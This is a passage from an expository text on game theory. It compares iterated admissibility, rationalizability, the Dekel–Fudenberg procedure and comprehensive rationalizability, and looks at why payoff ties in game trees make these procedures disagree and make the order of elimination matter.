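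No mixture strictly dominates z. A mixture with weight p on x gives 3p against L, which is more than 1 only if p is above 1/3, and 3 − 3p against C, which is more than 2 only if p is below 1/3. So v is zero. Row z is a best reply only to the belief that L and C are equally likely and R is impossible, and under that belief all three rows have an expected payoff of 1.5.

This one coincidence is enough to make the procedures give different predictions. Rationalizability deletes nothing, since every column is player 2's best reply to some row and every row is a best reply to some belief. The two cautious procedures delete z, the only row to which R is a best reply. Both L and C then strictly dominate R, so the prediction is x or y for player 1 and L or C for player 2.

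Some of player 1's payoffs are equal across different columns. If we add 10 to each of player 1's payoffs in column C, all nine become different and every comparison between rows stays the same.

Changing z's payoff against L is enough to break the coincidence:

- **At 1.01**, v is −0.005 and z is admissible. For example, it is the only best reply when L and C have probability 0.4995 each and R has 0.001. All three procedures keep everything.
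- **At 0.99**, v is 0.005 and z is strictly dominated. All three procedures delete z and then R.

The equality that matters here is the one for a row on the line through two others, applied to the first two columns alone.

This cannot happen in a smaller matrix. If a player has only two strategies, a mixture of the others is just the other strategy, so weak dominance without strict dominance requires a tie. If there are only two columns, suppose a mixture gives the same payoff as z in one column and a higher payoff in the other. Without ties between pure strategies, the mixture must include one strategy that does better than z in the column where the payoffs are equal and one that does worse there. Moving a little weight from the worse strategy to the better one puts the mixture ahead in both columns, so z is strictly dominated. With three columns, as in the example, the same shift can help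 against L and hurt against C.

### Equilibria in almost all matrices

A parallel theorem holds for Nash equilibrium. Harsanyi proved in 1973 that in almost all payoff matrices every equilibrium is "regular", a technical condition that makes equilibria behave well under small payoff changes. Van Damme (1981) proved in *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form* that every regular equilibrium is both perfect and proper, so in almost all matrices these two refinements exclude no equilibria.

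The definition of regularity, as set out by van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, starts from a fact about equilibrium. A player either doesn't use a strategy or gets the same expected payoff from it as from the equilibrium as a whole. So, for each strategy, the following product is zero:

(probability of the strategy) × (its expected payoff − the player's expected payoff).

After we drop one redundant equation for each player, there are as many equations as unknown probabilities. An equilibrium is regular if the matrix of partial derivatives of this system is invertible at that equilibrium. A small change in the payoffs moves a regular equilibrium slightly but can't make it vanish or split in two.

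A two-by-two game with one variable payoff, e, shows how regularity can fail:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | e, e |

Let p be the probability of U and q the probability of L. The two equations are

p(1 − p)[q − e(1 − q)] = 0 and q(1 − q)[p − e(1 − p)] = 0.

At the combination (D, R), both p and q are zero. The matrix of derivatives there has −e on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is e², and it is invertible unless e = 0.

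If e is 0.01, there are three equilibria: (U, L), (D, R), and a mixed one in which the row player chooses U and the column player chooses L, each with a probability of about 1%. If e is −0.01, only (U, L) is left. At e = 0 there are two, (U, L) and (D, R), but the second is not perfect, because U is better than D if there is any chance of L. The number v for D also changes sign at e = 0. It is −0.01 when e is 0.01, and 0.01 when e is −0.01. Having two equilibria at e = 0 is itself unusual, since almost all matrices have an odd number.

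The proof that such cases are rare uses Sard's theorem. For a smooth map between two spaces of the same dimension, the values at points where the matrix of derivatives is not invertible form a null set. For example, the map that sends x to x² has only one such point, x = 0, and only one such value, 0. Harsanyi constructed a polynomial map whose values are games and whose matrix of derivatives is non-invertible exactly at irregular equilibria. Every game with an irregular equilibrium is therefore one of these exceptional values, so such games form a null set.

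For two players, both theorems hold if no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than the number of pure strategies it uses. Almost all two-player matrices satisfy this condition, which makes every weakly dominated strategy strictly dominated. Van Damme notes that it also makes every equilibrium regular. The condition carries over to later rounds because a strictly dominated strategy is never a best reply, so deleting it doesn't change the best replies to any belief about the strategies that remain. The matrix with rows x, y and z fails the condition because the even mixture of L and C uses two strategies but has three best replies.

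Equilibrium and rationalizability can give different predictions even for generic payoffs. If e is 1 in the game above, both strategies of each player are rationalizable, so player 1 may choose U expecting L while player 2 chooses R expecting D. The result, (U, R), is not an equilibrium, even if we change the payoffs slightly. For almost all matrices, caution makes no difference to either concept, but it can still matter whether players' expectations about each other are correct.

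Both theorems assume that every cell of the matrix can have its own payoffs. Van Damme warns that Harsanyi's theorem may therefore have limited value for games defined as trees, whose matrices repeat payoffs in several cells.

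## Two cautious procedures that differ only at an exact indifference

Under rationalizability, the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure and iterated admissibility, a deleted strategy has no further influence, because each round starts from the matrix that the previous round left. In 2019, Heifetz and colleagues proposed comprehensive rationalizability, which instead moves a rejected strategy to the bottom of a ranking, where it can still break ties. Its prediction can differ greatly from that of iterated admissibility, but only if the payoffs satisfy an exact equality.

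### A first belief and its back-ups

A lexicographic belief is a finite list of beliefs in which each later belief matters only when the earlier ones leave a tie. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by the first letter and then, among words that share it, by the second.

Heifetz and colleagues put two conditions on the list of beliefs. Each of the opponents' strategies must get positive probability in at least one belief, which makes the player cautious. The beliefs must also have disjoint supports, meaning that no strategy gets positive probability in more than one of them. The list therefore sorts the opponents' strategies into tiers. A player "assumes" a set of strategies if every strategy in the set is in an earlier tier than every strategy outside it.

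Comprehensive rationalizability then runs as follows.

1. Keep each strategy that is a best reply to at least one such list. These are exactly the strategies that are not weakly dominated.
2. Rule out every list that does not assume the opponents' surviving strategies. Keep each strategy that is a best reply to a list that remains.
3. Repeat step 2 with the new survivors, while still requiring the lists to assume the earlier sets of survivors too. Stop when nothing changes.

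Because the requirements accumulate, a strategy eliminated later always ranks above one eliminated earlier. At least one strategy of each player survives. Every survivor also survives the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, since a best reply to a list of beliefs is also a best reply to the first belief, which puts probability only on strategies that survived the previous round.

### Three rows and a dead column

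Heifetz and colleagues introduce the procedure with this game:

| | b | c | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 4, 1 | 0, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **y** | 0, 1 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **z** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |

In the first round, both procedures reject only column a, because it gives player 2 less than b in every row. Row x is the best reply to a, and y is the best reply to c. Row z is the only best reply if player 1 thinks a and c are equally likely, with an expected payoff of 2.5 compared with 2 for each of the other rows, and it is still the only best reply if b gets a little probability. Player 2 does best with c against x and y, and with b against z.

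Let q be the probability of c in a belief about the two remaining columns. Row x then gives 4 − 4q, y gives 4q and z gives 2. Row z is a best reply only at q = 1/2, where all three rows give 2. Iterated admissibility keeps z because this belief gives both remaining columns positive probability. The procedure stops here, leaving every row and two columns.

Under comprehensive rationalizability, player 1's list of beliefs must rank b and c above a. If the first belief has q below 1/2, x is the best reply, and if q is above 1/2, y is. At q = 1/2 the rows tie, and player 1 turns to the next belief, which can only be that player 2 chooses a. Against a, x gives 4, z gives 3 and y gives 0, so x is the best reply. Row z is therefore never a best reply, and the procedure demotes it.

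Player 2 must now rank x and y above z. Player 1 gets 2 from c and 1 from b against either x or y, so b is eliminated next. Once player 1 ranks c first, y is player 2's only best reply.

| Round | Iterated admissibility removes | Comprehensive rationalizability demotes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a |
| 2 | nothing | z |
| 3 | | b |
| 4 | | x |
| Prediction | x, y or z against b or c | (y, c) |

No tie in this matrix affects a choice. The coincidence is that z matches the even mixture of x and y in columns b and c. The matrix in the previous section with columns L, C and R has a similar coincidence, but there the mixture beats z in the third column, which has not been eliminated at that point, so the mixture weakly dominates z. Here z gets 3 in column a and the mixture gets 2, so z survives the first round. After that round, a plays no part in iterated admissibility.

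### Changing the payoffs of one row

If z's payoff in columns b and c is 2 + d instead of 2, the first round is the same as before for any d between −1 and 2.

If d is 0.01, z gives 2.01 when b and c are equally likely, and x and y give 2. Row z is then the only best reply to that first belief, so player 1 has no tie to break and column a is irrelevant. Both procedures stop after the first round. If d is −0.01, z gives 1.99 under the same belief, and the even mixture of x and y strictly dominates z once a is removed. Back-up beliefs cannot justify keeping z, because player 1 uses them only to choose among strategies tied for best. Both procedures then remove z, b and x, in that order.

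| d | Iterated admissibility | Comprehensive rationalizability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | x, y or z against b or c | x, y or z against b or c |
| 0 | x, y or z against b or c | (y, c) |
| −0.01 | (y, c) | (y, c) |

The same pattern holds for all d between −1 and 2. At d = 0, iterated admissibility gives the same answer as for slightly larger d, while comprehensive rationalizability gives the same answer as for slightly smaller d. Rationalizability and the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure agree with iterated admissibility in every row of the table, so comprehensive rationalizability is the only one of the four that differs.

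### Neither procedure is sharper

In that game comprehensive rationalizability makes the more precise prediction. A second example from Heifetz and colleagues, with one more row and some different payoffs for player 2, reverses this:

| | b | c | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 4, 1 | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **y** | 0, 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **z** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **w** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 5, 0 |

Column a is again deleted first. Iterated admissibility then deletes w, which gives player 1 zero against b and c, but keeps z for the same reason as before. Against the remaining rows, b and c give player 2 the same payoff at x and y, and b gives more at z, so b weakly dominates c. Once c is deleted, x is player 1's best row and the prediction is (x, b).

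Comprehensive rationalizability demotes z and w together in the second round, so player 2 must rank x and y above both. Since b and c tie against x and y, player 2's choice depends on the demoted rows, where b does better against z and c does better against w. Player 2 may rank either z or w higher, so both columns survive. The final prediction is x or y for player 1 and b or c for player 2.

Here too, the procedures give different answers only at an exact indifference. If z's payoffs in columns b and c are 2 + d for a small positive d, both procedures keep z long enough to eliminate c, and both predict (x, b). If d is slightly negative, both eliminate z along with w and keep two rows and two columns. When d is zero, iterated admissibility again gives the same answer as for positive d, and comprehensive rationalizability gives the same answer as for negative d, but this time positive d leads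 to the single prediction.

A best reply to a list of beliefs is also a best reply to a single belief, which we can build by mixing the beliefs on the list with rapidly shrinking weights. So if the two procedures have agreed up to some round, iterated admissibility keeps every strategy that comprehensive rationalizability keeps in the next round. In the first round where they differ, comprehensive rationalizability therefore removes more. After that, either procedure may keep strategies that the other removes, because the extra strategy that comprehensive rationalizability removed may have been the only one against which some other strategy did worse than an alternative. In the second game, z was the only surviving row against which c did worse than b.

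### Conditions for agreement

Heifetz and colleagues prove that in a two-player game where one player has only two strategies, the procedures remove the same strategies in every round, whatever the payoffs. The first round is the same under both procedures, and in later rounds demoted strategies could matter only by breaking ties.

If R has been eliminated, several of player 1's rows may do equally well against L, and comprehensive rationalizability uses R to break the tie. But a row that ties with another against L and does worse against R is weakly dominated, so the first round already eliminated it and the tie-breaker removes nothing more.

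If instead some rows have gone and both columns remain, player 2 compares L and R against the surviving rows. If each column is better in some surviving row, both procedures keep both. If L is better in some surviving row and worse in none, both procedures drop R. If L and R tie in every surviving row, the comparison depends on the demoted rows. If only one column were ever better in those rows, it would weakly dominate the other in the full matrix, and the other would have gone in the first round. So either each column is better in some demoted row or the two tie in all of them, and both columns stay.

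Their three-by-three game is therefore as small as a two-player example of disagreement can be. For larger matrices, they show that the procedures agree if every strategy that survives a round of iterated admissibility is the *only* best reply, among that round's survivors, to some belief that gives positive probability to all the opposing strategies left by the previous round. That belief can go first on the list, with the demoted strategies in the back-up beliefs, in whatever order the earlier rounds require. The first belief produces no tie, so the back-ups are never needed and the strategy also survives comprehensive rationalizability. The other half of the proof is the argument about mixing a list into one belief.

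If the number v from the previous section is negative for a strategy, that strategy is the only best reply to some full-support belief, so the condition holds. A strategy with a positive v doesn't survive, so the condition can fail for a surviving strategy only when v = 0. In the three-by-three game, z has v = −0.5 in the full matrix, but z's v becomes −d after column a is eliminated, and the condition fails at d = 0.

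Outside the closed null set of payoffs that make v zero in some reduced matrix, every survivor of every round therefore satisfies the condition. Comprehensive rationalizability gives the same answer as the other three procedures there, and so for almost all matrices. The condition can also hold inside the null set, and Heifetz and colleagues apply it to voting, pricing and money-division games with many ties.

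### Can an irrational opponent play a rational strategy?

Both procedures require the opponents' surviving strategies to come first in a player's beliefs, but they differ in what may come afterwards. In 1995 Dale Stahl defined lexicographic rationalizability. In the form given in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023), it matches comprehensive rationalizability except that a strategy may appear in several beliefs on the same list. Stahl proved that it leaves the same strategies as iterated admissibility in every round, so comprehensive rationalizability differs from iterated admissibility only because it requires the beliefs on a list to have disjoint supports.

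The three-by-three game illustrates this condition. Suppose player 1 first believes that b and c are equally likely and then, as a back-up, that a and c are equally likely. The rows tie under the first belief. Under the second, x and y give 2 and z gives 2.5, so z is the best choice. The same is true for any back-up belief that divides the probability between a and c, with a's share between 2/5 and 2/3. If the supports must be disjoint, the back-up belief can't include c, so only a can break the tie, and z is no longer the best choice.

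An anonymous *Referee Report* (2017) on a draft of the paper by Heifetz and colleagues gives a reason for c to appear twice. Even if rational players choose only admissible strategies, irrational players may choose them too. An admissible strategy is a best reply to *some* full-support belief, but a player who holds a different belief may still choose it. Suppose player 2 is certain that player 1 will choose z, but plays c, for a payoff of 1, instead of b, for a payoff of 2. The choice is irrational, though c is admissible. Since an irrational opponent could do anything, a belief for the case where player 2 is irrational could include all three columns.

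The referee distinguished an "IA thinker" from a "CR thinker". An IA thinker ranks several explanations for each strategy. On seeing c, this player would attribute it to good reasoning by player 2, but would have left an infinitesimal probability for a blunder. A CR thinker gives each strategy only the most rational explanation available. The referee did not think either attitude was objectively better, but remarked that the informal story people tell to justify iterated admissibility leads more naturally to comprehensive rationalizability.

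Heifetz and colleagues illustrate their view with the discovery of an unknown Dostoyevsky manuscript. They want a rational reader to conclude that Dostoyevsky wrote it, not a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random. The referee replied that a reader who follows iterated admissibility concludes the same thing but keeps an infinitesimal probability for the monkey. The published paper describes the contrast this way, with its own reader giving the monkey no probability at all. The attitudes differ, but the example does little to show which is right, because a long novel is much harder to produce by accident than a choice between three columns.

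Brandenburger and colleagues also impose disjoint supports, but their analysis leads to iterated admissibility because their lists rank pairs, each made up of a strategy and a description of the beliefs of the player who chooses it. The strategy c chosen by a rational player and the same strategy chosen by an irrational one are different pairs, so one can come early in the list and the other late. Heifetz and colleagues apply the condition to strategies alone, so both pairs must get any probability they have from the same belief on the list. The rational pair can then be infinitely more likely than the irrational one only if the irrational one has probability zero, so the list must exclude the irrational explanation of c.

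That explanation looks harder to defend in an earlier version of the game, which Battigalli gave to Brandenburger and colleagues. Player 1's payoffs are the same, but player 2 gets 0 from a and 1 from each of b and c, whatever player 1 does, so choosing b over c, or c over b, never hurts player 2. Choosing either is irrational only if player 2 is incautious and rules out some of player 1's rows. Brandenburger and colleagues argue that players who consider everything possible should also consider it possible that their opponent doesn't. If player 1 does so, z can survive, as it does under iterated admissibility. Comprehensive rationalizability demotes z and stops there, since player 2 remains indifferent between b and c.

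### The dispute over disjoint supports

Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, argue that there is no good reason to require disjoint supports. Someone may be confident that a coin is fair and hold the back-up hypothesis that it is biased towards heads. Heads has positive probability under both hypotheses, and this does not seem confused.

They also show that hypotheses with disjoint supports can overlap when we look at only part of a belief. Suppose two players each have actions A, B and C. An observer's main hypothesis is that each player independently picks A or B with equal probability. The back-up hypothesis is that they coordinate on (A, C) or (C, A) with equal probability. No pair of actions has positive probability under both hypotheses. But for either player alone, the main hypothesis allows A or B and the back-up allows A or C, so both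 allow A. Beliefs about a game are usually part of someone's beliefs about a larger situation, and disjoint supports in the larger situation don't guarantee disjoint supports in the game.

Heifetz and colleagues defend the disjoint-supports condition by reading the second belief more narrowly, as what a player would think on learning that the opponent had done something the first belief ruled out. The second belief must then exclude everything the first allowed. The coin example doesn't fit this reading, because a toss that lands heads doesn't contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair. It fits better if the beliefs are rival theories of how an opponent chooses, and rival theories need not disagree about every strategy. Both readings seem coherent, so the coin example shows only that disjoint supports are optional.

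Dekel and colleagues were asking a different question, whether Brandenburger and colleagues' justification of iterated admissibility needs disjoint supports, and they proved that it does not. Siniscalchi told Heifetz and colleagues privately that the criticism was about the logic of iterated admissibility and did not apply to their own idea, which was different.

Heifetz and colleagues saw another advantage in their procedure. They proved that it yields exactly the strategies that players can choose if they are rational, assume in this strict sense that their opponents are rational, assume that their opponents assume it, and so on without end. Brandenburger and colleagues could justify any finite number of rounds of iterated admissibility, but they showed that the endless chain of assumptions is impossible in a large class of models of players' beliefs. Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common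 Assumption of Rationality*, later constructed models outside that class in which the endless chain is possible, and proved that it leads exactly to iterated admissibility, although their construction depends on the game. Catonini and De Vito instead weakened the notion of assumption and obtained the same result in a single model that works for every game with the same strategy sets.

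## Game trees build ties into their matrices

For almost all matrices of a given size, the four procedures described so far give the same prediction. That result applies when the payoffs in each cell can vary independently. They can't when players move one after another, because several combinations of strategies lead to the same end of the game and share its payoffs. The matrices of such a game can all lie inside the null set of exceptions, so procedures that agree for almost all matrices can disagree for a large share of that game's matrices.

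### From a tree to a matrix

A game tree, or extensive form, shows who moves when and what each mover knows about earlier moves. It begins at a single point and branches at each decision, and every path ends with a payoff for each player. A strategy in such a game specifies a move for every decision the player might face, including those that play may never reach.

In *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, Apt and Simon (2022) describe how to convert a game tree into a payoff matrix. We list each player's plans as rows or columns. For each combination of plans, we follow the moves from the start of the tree to an end point and copy the payoffs there into the matching cell.

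In the game of Matching Pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose player 2 sees player 1's coin first. Player 2 then has four plans: always heads, always tails, copy player 1, or do the opposite. The matrix has two rows and four columns, but the tree has only four end points, so each end point fills two cells. If player 1 shows heads, for example, "always heads" and "copy" lead to the same end point. With a payoff for each player at each end point, the tree has eight payoffs, while a general matrix of this size has sixteen. The matrices that come from the tree therefore form a null set, because they lie in an eight-dimensional subspace of a sixteen-dimensional space.

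The repetition can be enormous. In the Ultimatum game, player 1 demands a whole-number percentage of a good, from 0 to 100, and player 2 accepts or rejects the split. If player 2 rejects, both get nothing. The tree has 202 end points. But a plan for player 2 specifies an answer to each of the 101 possible demands, so there are 2¹⁰¹ plans, and the payoffs at each end point appear in 2¹⁰⁰ cells of the matrix.

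### The entry game

A firm (player 1) decides whether to enter a market that another firm (player 2) controls. If player 1 stays out, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 2. If player 1 enters, player 2 either fights a price war, which gives each firm −1, or accommodates player 1, which gives each firm 1.

| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Player 2's two strategies differ only in what player 2 does after entry, so they lead to the same end point if player 1 stays out. Each player must therefore get the same payoff in both cells of the top row, which gives one equation per player. The tree has three end points and so six payoffs, while a two-by-two matrix has eight. The matrices that satisfy the two equations are the ones this tree can produce, and they form a six-dimensional subspace of the eight-dimensional space of two-by-two games.

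Accommodate weakly dominates Fight, because the two give player 2 the same payoff if player 1 stays out, and Accommodate gives more if player 1 enters. Small changes to the end-point payoffs can't make the dominance strict. If player 2 got 2.03 from an unchallenged market instead of 2, both cells in the top row would change by the same amount, and the tie would remain. The number v, whose sign separates dominated from undominated strategies, is exactly zero for Fight whenever player 2 prefers to accommodate after entry.

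Rationalizability keeps all four strategies. Player 2 can justify Fight by being certain that player 1 will stay out, since Fight and Accommodate then give player 2 the same payoff. Player 1 can justify Out by expecting Fight, and In by expecting Accommodate. Iterated admissibility deletes Fight in the first round. Player 1 then gets 1 from In and 0 from Out, so the prediction is entry followed by accommodation. The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure and comprehensive rationalizability give the same prediction. All these predictions stay the same if we change every end-point payoff by less than 0.5.

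Rationalizability and iterated admissibility leave different sets of end points whenever player 1's payoff from staying out lies strictly between the payoffs from the two kinds of entry and player 2 is not indifferent after entry. If we draw the six payoffs independently from the same density, this happens one time in three. In another third of cases, staying out is better for player 1 than either kind of entry. Both procedures then predict Out, but rationalizability keeps both of player 2's plans and iterated admissibility keeps only one. The two procedures agree completely only in the remaining third, where both kinds of entry are better for player 1 than staying out.

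A cautious player 2 has a full-support belief, which gives In positive probability, however small. The choice between Fight and Accommodate matters only if player 1 enters, so player 2 chooses the plan that is better after entry, just as someone who had seen player 1 enter would.

If we forget the tree and change one cell alone, the disagreement disappears. The following table varies player 2's payoff when player 1 stays out and player 2 plans to fight:

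| Player 2's payoff at (Out, Fight) | Rationalizability | Iterated admissibility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | all four strategies | all four strategies |
| 2 | all four strategies | In, Accommodate |
| 1.99 | In, Accommodate | In, Accommodate |

At 2.01, Fight is the only best reply to Out, so neither player has a dominated strategy. At 1.99, Accommodate strictly dominates Fight. But the matrices in the first and last rows can't come from this tree, because player 2's payoff would have to depend on an intention to fight that player 2 never acts on. The disagreement is therefore rare in the space of all two-by-two matrices but common in the space of payoffs on this tree.

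The theorem about regular equilibria fails in the same way. As van Damme remarks, any nontrivial tree produces a matrix that is "not in general position", and so not regular. (A tree that merely represents simultaneous choices is an exception, because it has one end point for each cell.) In the entry game, player 1 is willing to stay out whenever player 2 fights with a probability of at least 1/2. Player 2 is willing to use any such probability, because the plan doesn't affect the payoffs when player 1 stays out. The game therefore has infinitely many equilibria in which player 1 stays out, as well as the one with entry and accommodation. The equilibria in which player 1 stays out aren't isolated, so they can't be regular, and small changes to the end-point payoffs don't change this. They all lead to the same end point, so they count as one outcome in Kreps and Wilson's theorem.

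### Ties between end points

Ties like those in the top row of the entry game are harmless in the sense that player 2's choice doesn't affect the result. Both plans lead to the same end point, so they give player 2 the same payoff. A tie between two different end points can matter if the player who chooses between them is the one who is indifferent.

Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, makes this distinction precise. Take any two end points and find the last decision that the paths to them have in common. The player who moves there chooses between the two paths. There is a relevant tie if that player gets the same payoff at both end points. A game without relevant ties satisfies

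uᵢ(z) ≠ uᵢ(z′)

for every pair of different end points z and z′, where i is the player who decides between them.

In the entry game, player 1 chooses between staying out and entering, so player 1's payoff from Out must differ from the payoffs when player 2 fights entry and when player 2 accommodates it. Player 2 chooses between Fight and Accommodate, so those must give player 2 different payoffs. These three conditions rule out all relevant ties. Player 2 could get 2 from both Out and accommodation without creating a relevant tie, because player 1 decides which of them occurs.

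A tree without chance moves has one such condition for each pair of end points, or K(K − 1)/2 conditions for K end points. Each condition fails only on a hyperplane in the space of payoffs, so almost all payoffs on a given tree have no relevant ties. Here we can identify the exceptions by checking a finite list of equalities.

Battigalli restates the condition in terms of plans. If a player can change the end point while the others' plans stay fixed, the change also affects that player's own payoff. Suppose two of a player's plans lead to different end points against the same plans of the others. The two paths must split at one of this player's own decisions, because everyone else follows the same plan in both cases. The absence of relevant ties then makes the payoffs different. With chance moves, two plans that lead to different probability distributions over end points must give the player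 different expected payoffs.

The Ultimatum game has 5,151 relevant ties. Player 1 gets zero from every rejected demand and from an accepted demand of 0, and ties among these outcomes account for 5,150 of the total. The remaining tie is for player 2, who gets nothing whether they accept or reject a demand of 100, though their choice determines whether player 1 gets 100 or nothing.

Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, argues that small changes in payoffs can't settle cases like this, because an indifferent player's choice can greatly affect the other players' payoffs and therefore their behavior. Suppose fighting in the entry game gave player 2 a payoff of 1, the same as accommodating. Player 1 should then enter if player 2 will accommodate and stay out if player 2 will fight. Adding 0.01 to player 2's payoff from fighting makes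 Out the prediction, and subtracting 0.01 makes it In, so these changes don't show what to predict when the payoffs are tied. Megiddo proposes to resolve such ties by looking at the other players' payoffs, for example with a Tit-for-Tat rule. A player 2 who had lost a unit because of the entry might then fight, since fighting would give the same payoff as accommodating.

### When the order of removal matters

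Indifference that affects other people is also what makes the order of deletion matter. Consider this matrix:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row M weakly dominates T and B. If we delete only T, then R weakly dominates L, because both columns give player 2 a payoff of 1 against M, and R is better against B. After we delete L, rows M and B remain, and both give the payoffs (2, 1). If we instead delete only B, then L weakly dominates R, and deleting R leaves T and M, which both give the payoffs (1, 1). Iterated admissibility deletes T and B at once and keeps M against both columns.

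When player 1 chooses M, player 2 is indifferent between L and R, but player 1 gets 1 from one column and 2 from the other. The row we delete first determines how player 2 breaks the tie, and therefore player 1's payoff. The Edinburgh matrix works the same way. Against B, player 2 gets 4 from either column, while player 1 gets 6 or 4 depending on the column.

A relevant tie can have this effect in a tree too. Suppose accommodated entry gives player 1 a payoff of 0 in the entry game, and the other payoffs stay the same. Out then weakly dominates In, and Accommodate still weakly dominates Fight. If we delete In first, player 1 stays out. If we delete Fight first, player 1 gets 0 from both Out and In, so we can't delete either, and entry remains possible. This matters to player 2, who gets 2 if player 1 stays out and 1 if player 1 enters. Chen and Micali, in *The order independence of iterated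 dominance in extensive games*, also note that the end points that survive iterated weak dominance may depend on the order of elimination.

### The Marx–Swinkels condition

Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, identified a class of games in which the order doesn't matter. The condition that defines it is called "transference of decision-maker indifference". Fix the strategies of everyone except player i. If player i gets the same payoff from two strategies r and t, then everyone else must also get the same payoff from them:

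if uᵢ(r, s) = uᵢ(t, s), then uⱼ(r, s) = uⱼ(t, s) for every player j,

where s stands for the others' strategies. The matrix with rows T, M and B violates this condition only when player 1 chooses M.

Every tree without relevant ties satisfies the condition. In such a tree, if two plans give a player the same payoff against the same plans of the others, Battigalli's restatement implies that both lead to the same end point, so everyone else's payoffs are the same too. The argument also holds when players can't see each other's moves. Almost all payoffs on any given tree have no relevant ties, so the condition holds for almost all payoffs. With Battigalli's version of the definition, the same reasoning extends to chance moves.

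The condition also holds in some games with many relevant ties. Apt and Simon point out that if two players have strictly opposed interests, one player's indifference always implies the other's. Chess has many relevant ties because it has only three results and an enormous number of end points, but when one player is indifferent between two draws, so is the other. Voting games in which every voter strictly ranks the candidates also satisfy the condition, since a voter is indifferent between two outcomes only when the same candidate wins in both, and then every other voter is indifferent too. McFarland-Marx and Swinkels (1993), in *Order Independence for Iterated Weak Dominance*, an earlier version of the paper, stressed that the condition covers some important games that have no generic tree.

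For games outside this class, Marx and Swinkels defined a more restrictive kind of weak dominance, called "nice". One strategy nicely dominates another if it weakly dominates it and, wherever the two tie for the player who is choosing, they also tie for everyone else. The order of deletion doesn't matter under nice dominance. In the matrix above, M nicely dominates T and B, but after we delete either row, the remaining weak dominance between L and R isn't nice. Nice elimination therefore leaves M against both columns, with possible payoffs (1, 1) and (2, 1). In every game, the result of nice elimination is an upper bound on what ordinary weak elimination can leave in any order. If the game satisfies the transference condition, the two kinds of dominance are the same.

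### Why the order stops mattering

In finite games, strict dominance is hereditary, which Apt (2010), in *Direct Proofs of Order Independence*, defines to mean that a dominated strategy is still dominated after we delete some of the other dominated strategies. Suppose one person deletes every dominated strategy in a round and another deletes only some. Under a hereditary type of dominance, the second person can catch up by deleting the rest in the next round, so any two different first rounds can still lead to the same game. If the process must end after finitely many steps, Newman's lemma (1942) then guarantees a single final result.

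Weak dominance isn't hereditary, but the transference condition makes it nearly so. Suppose t weakly dominates s, and we delete some strategies other than s. Some remaining strategy, either t or, if t is gone, one that dominated it, still does at least as well as s against everything left. If it does better than s somewhere, s is still weakly dominated and we can delete it later. If it never does better, the two strategies give the player the same payoff in every remaining case, and the condition implies that they give everyone else the same payoffs too, so s is a duplicate and keeping it changes nobody's payoffs.

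That is why "the same result" has a looser meaning here than it does for strict dominance. *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* gives a small example:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

Every tie in this matrix is shared by both players. T weakly dominates B, and L weakly dominates R. If we delete B first, T remains against both columns. If we delete R first, both rows remain against L. The surviving strategies differ, but every remaining cell contains (2, 1). When we merge strategies that give everyone the same payoffs, both results shrink to a single cell. By Marx and Swinkels's theorem, any two complete eliminations are identical once we merge such duplicates and ignore the strategies' names.

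Duplicates are common in matrices that come from trees. Suppose player 1 could retreat or stay after a fight in the entry game. A complete plan would then specify both whether to enter and what to do after a fight, so two plans would begin with Out. They lead to the same end point whatever player 2 does, so it makes no difference which one survives elimination.

For a tree without relevant ties, the theorem also implies that different orders of deletion leave the same end points. Any two end points give different payoffs to the player who decides between them, so the same list of payoffs can't come from two different end points. We can therefore use whichever order is most convenient, including one that starts with the last moves of the tree, which links weak dominance to backward induction.

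*Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance* (Østerdal, 2003) gives an independent proof for elimination by pure strategies. It also shows that after k rounds of deleting only some of the weakly dominated strategies, at most k more rounds are enough to reach what k rounds of deleting all of them would have left, apart from duplicates. So under the transference condition, the rule in iterated admissibility that everyone deletes at once is only a convenience. Østerdal traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Gretlein on games in which players have strict preferences over outcomes.

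Swinkels and Marx later published a correction to their original article (*Corrigendum*, 2001). The order-independence result doesn't depend on that article alone, since Østerdal proves it for pure strategies, and *Uniform Proofs* contains separate proofs for pure strategies and for mixtures.

### Mixtures need a stronger condition

The transference condition compares pure strategies, but iterated admissibility also deletes strategies that only a mixture dominates. A small change to the three-by-three game of Heifetz and colleagues shows that the condition isn't strong enough for that. We lower player 1's payoff from z against a from 3 to 1:

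| | b | c | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 4, 1 | 0, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **y** | 0, 1 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **z** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

Neither player gets the same payoff from two pure strategies against the same choice by the other, so the transference condition holds automatically, but the order of deletion still matters. The even mixture of x and y gives 2 in every column, so it weakly dominates z. If we delete z first, c strictly dominates a and b, and the prediction is (y, c). If we delete a first, z matches the mixture in both remaining columns and is no longer dominated. Player 2 then does best with b against z and with c against the other rows, so we can't delete anything else.

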